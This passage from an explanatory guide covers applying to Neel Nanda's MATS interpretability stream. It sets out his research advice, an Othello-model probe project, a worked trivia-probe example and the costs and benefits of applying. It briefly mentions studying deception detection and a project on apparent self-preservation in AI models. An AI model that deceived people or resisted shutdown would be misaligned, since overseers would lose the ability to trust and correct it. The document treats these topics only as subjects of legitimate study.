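Nanda accepts any interpretability topic that shows strong research skill, but he is more excited by topics that match his current interests. He used to hope that researchers could completely reverse-engineer a model into terms a person could follow, but he is now pessimistic about that. He prefers to study high-level behavior, such as why a model did something concerning, or to use interpretability for practical jobs such as detecting deception. Newcomers often learn the field from older papers and choose a topic he has moved on from. In 2025 he gave three examples of such topics: studying small models trained on artificial tasks, finding which components of a model carry out a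 task by changing them and watching the effect, and making minor improvements to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

Nanda also wants applicants to try the obvious method first. If a model behaves strangely, reading its chain of thought or changing a few words in the prompt may explain why. In a project he supervised on apparent self-preservation in AI models, the researchers started this way and never needed anything more complicated.

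Nanda tells new researchers to assume that a result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, especially if it is exciting. He also tells them to spend five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be wrong before they test it. He thinks a careful negative result is much better than a weakly supported positive one. He suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything. Even then, a 12-hour project has time for only a few dead ends.

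The write-up deserves a good share of the time. Nanda expects readers to remember only a few sentences of any paper, so he recommends building a paper around one to three claims and the evidence for each. He also likes to see randomly chosen examples from the data, since an applicant can make almost any result look convincing by showing only the best examples.

### An application project about Othello

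Nanda's admissions document linked to successful past write-ups, which are the best guide to the standard he expects. *Othello GPT 1* (2025) is a public account of a project for an earlier round. It is useful whether or not it succeeded, because the applicant explains what went wrong.

The applicant studied a small model that had learned to play Othello on a 6×6 board only from lists of moves. Its top choice for the next move is legal 99.97% of the time. Earlier work had shown that probes, which are small classifiers, could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The applicant wanted to know how the model computes that state. They trained many probes, most of which weren't very useful, and this slowed their progress.

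They then used Nanda's application as a reason to finish something, and gave themselves 16 hours over two days. They narrowed the question to how the model computes which squares are empty. They found one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a sequence, that seemed to compute whether a single square, D5, was empty. But the plots of the head's weights were hard to interpret, and the applicant called the original conclusion "fairly lacklustre".

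After the sprint, the applicant made a few quick fixes that made the result much clearer. They had assumed that the model represents a move's position in the game the same way in every layer, but found that this signal disappeared before the layer they were studying. They trained a new probe for position and another for the latest move, and found a better way to plot the weights. They could then see the mechanism. If someone has played D5, the head marks the square as occupied. Otherwise, it defaults to the first position in the game and marks the square as empty.

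Narrowing the question was a good decision, but it would have been better to check that assumption earlier. During the sprint, the applicant also couldn't explain why the model would use a whole attention head on one square when it seemed to have already computed which squares were empty. It's fine to leave a puzzle like this unsolved, as long as the summary mentions it. The topic would probably be a weaker choice now, because it involves a small model and an artificial task.

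### A worked example

Suppose an applicant wants to find out if a model's internal activity shows, before it answers a question, whether it has learned the answer. If so, developers might be able to catch made-up answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

She asks a model several thousand trivia questions, ten times each. She keeps 1,000 that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong. She then trains a probe on the model's internal activity at the end of each question, before the answer begins. On questions held back from training, the probe separates the two groups with 84% accuracy, while guessing would get 50%.

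She then reads 20 questions from each group and notices that the obscure ones, which the model can't answer, tend to be longer. For example, the model can answer "What is the capital of France?" but not "Who won the silver medal in the women's javelin at the 1971 Pan American Games?" A classifier given only the number of words gets 81%, so the probe may be detecting length rather than knowledge.

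To separate the two explanations, she tests the probe on 200 new pairs of questions, each with one that the model can answer and one of the same length that it can't. The probe should still score about 84% if it detects whether the model can answer, and about 50% if it detects length. It scores 56%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it was mostly detecting length.

That result applies only to the first probe, which may have relied on length because it was the easiest clue in the training data, even if a signal of knowledge was there too. So she trains new probes on other matched pairs, at eight different layers, and none gets above 60%. Finally, she simply asks the model whether it knows each answer, which gets 71% on the same 200 pairs.

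A weak executive summary would ignore everything after the first result:

> I discovered that language models have an internal sense of what they know. My probe detects it with 84% accuracy, far above chance, and developers could use it to stop models from making things up. Future work could extend this to larger models.

The 84% is a real result, but it doesn't support the first sentence. The applicant compares the probe with guessing, when the important comparison is with word count. She also hasn't tested whether the probe can stop a model from making anything up. A better summary would be:

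> I tested whether a probe can detect that a model knows the answer to a trivia question before it replies, and didn't find good evidence that it can. My first probe got 84%, but word count alone got 81%. On new questions matched for length, the probe fell to 56% (±5 points), so it had mostly learned to detect length. Probes trained on matched questions got at most 60% at the eight layers I tried. Asking the model directly got 71%, so the model has some usable information about what it knows, but my probes didn't find much of it. I only looked at the end of the question, and a probe might do better once the model has started to answer. I planned the matched test after noticing the difference in length. The appendix contains 20 randomly chosen pairs.

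This is a negative result, but a reader learns that anyone building such a probe should control for length, and that asking the model is a hard baseline to beat. The applicant also says which test she planned after seeing the data, so the reader can judge how much to trust that test.

Matching the questions for length rules out only length as an explanation. If a new probe had reached 80% on the matched pairs, she would have needed to check whether it was detecting something else, such as how famous each question's subject was.

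### Using language models

MATS bans applicants from using language models unless the instructions for a form or work test allow it. Nanda allowed them for his task and strongly recommended them for coding, writing and anything else, because he wanted to see how well applicants did research with the tools they would normally use. But applicants were responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and he said he would reject documents that read like careless generated text. Later rounds may have a different rule.

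In the trivia project, a language model could write the probe's training code in a few minutes, but it might put some of the same questions in both the training and test sets. That would make the probe look better than it is, and the applicant would be responsible for the mistake. Nanda advises researchers who let a model write most of the code for an important experiment to rewrite it by hand before publishing. That may take too long in a 12-hour project, but applicants can at least read the code behind their main result and check a few examples themselves.

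Applicants can also use a language model to criticize a draft, though its feedback tends to be too lenient. Nanda suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the draft and wants brutally honest feedback.

### Why the task is so long

Nanda gives two main reasons for asking for so much work. First, he wants to find the people with the most potential rather than the best credentials, and a research task is a fairly realistic test of research. He reports that five of his eight fellows in MATS 8.0 had minimal interpretability experience.

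This shows that newcomers can get in, but not how often, since he doesn't say how many applied. Someone new to interpretability may also have plenty of other research experience. As of August 2025, the 33 fellows in his four most recent cohorts included nine machine learning PhD students or recent graduates, as well as seven undergraduates and five former software engineers. Nanda calls the selection very noisy.

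His second reason is that the task should be useful even to people he rejects. He says that applicants often learn a lot, and that some he rejected enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue a research career. This is weak evidence about the typical applicant, because people who hated the task are less likely to tell him. But a beginner who finishes a small project gains practice and something to show other mentors, which people rarely get from filling in an application form.

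The total isn't extreme by MATS standards, since the Autumn 2026 applicant in the previous section spent 35 to 40 hours applying to nine ordinary streams. But applicants to Nanda's stream spend all their hours on a single mentor before getting any sign of interest, which is harder for people with children or a demanding job.

### Whether applying is worth the time

One person who began moving into AI safety in March 2025 spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, and later decided this was a mistake. They argued that repeated applications train people to look competent rather than be competent. They recommended choosing a risk to work on, finding people already working on it and offering them specific help for free. They thought a good volunteer was more likely to be hired or funded than someone applying from scratch. Their advice assumed readers had enough savings,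 and wasn't meant to discourage anyone with a good chance of acceptance from applying. Several people replied that many can't afford unpaid work, and that a few hours a week alongside a job is more realistic.

This is a good argument against spending months on forms and essays, but a weaker one against Nanda's task, because 12 hours on a research problem is already real work. An applicant can publish the result, as the Othello applicant did. But applicants work alone, and an existing team might benefit more from 12 hours spent on a problem it has.

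The organizers of a similar fellowship made the case for applying. They expected to accept about 3.5% of applicants and worried that the figure would put off good people. They treat an application as a bet, which we can write as:

expected value = *p* × (*S* + *V* − *C*) + *L* − *h* × *w*

Here *p* is the chance of an offer, *S* is the stipend, *V* is the value of everything else the fellowship brings, including benefits to the applicant's career and the world, and *C* is what the applicant would otherwise earn. *L* is the value of doing the application itself, *h* is the number of hours it takes, and *w* is the value of an hour.

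That fellowship's application takes only two to four hours, so in the organizers' example applying is worthwhile even for an undergraduate with a 2% chance. Nanda's takes about 14 hours, including the executive summary, so the decision is closer. Suppose an applicant has a 3.5% chance of reaching the research phase, which has a $19,200 stipend. They value the other benefits at $10,000, would otherwise earn $12,000 and value their time at $30 an hour. If we set *L* to zero, the expected value of applying is 0.035 × $17,200 − $420, or about $182.

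The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Worse case | Expected value | Better case | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer | 1% | −$248 | 10% | +$1,300 |
| Value of other benefits | $0 | −$168 | $30,000 | +$882 |
| Value of an hour | $60 | −$238 | $10 | +$462 |
| Hours | 22 | −$58 | 12 | +$242 |

The result depends most on the chance of an offer, and the applicant breaks even when that chance is about 2.4%. The calculation probably undervalues applying somewhat because it leaves out the exploration phase, which is paid and has four times as many places.

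An applicant who found the fellowship's low acceptance rate demotivating pointed out that a few people may have a good chance of getting in while most have almost none. If one applicant in ten has a 30% chance and the rest have a 0.6% chance, the average is still about 3.5%. With the other inputs unchanged, applying is worth about $4,700 to someone in the first group and about -$320 to someone in the second.

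The same applicant noted that people already applying to as many programs as they can would give up another application rather than free time. Fourteen hours is enough for four careful applications to ordinary MATS streams, so *w* should reflect the value of those applications.

The value of doing the task, *L*, also matters because the applicant gets it whatever Nanda decides, but has only a 3.5% chance of getting the stipend. Someone who would happily have spent those 14 hours on a small research project anyway can set *L* at $420, which cancels out the cost of applying.

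A beginner would learn more about their chances from doing a practice project for a day or two and comparing it with the successful examples than from any published rate. They can also stop partway through the real task. Someone who still has no promising question after four hours has used $120 worth of time instead of $420, and can spend the other ten hours on applications elsewhere.
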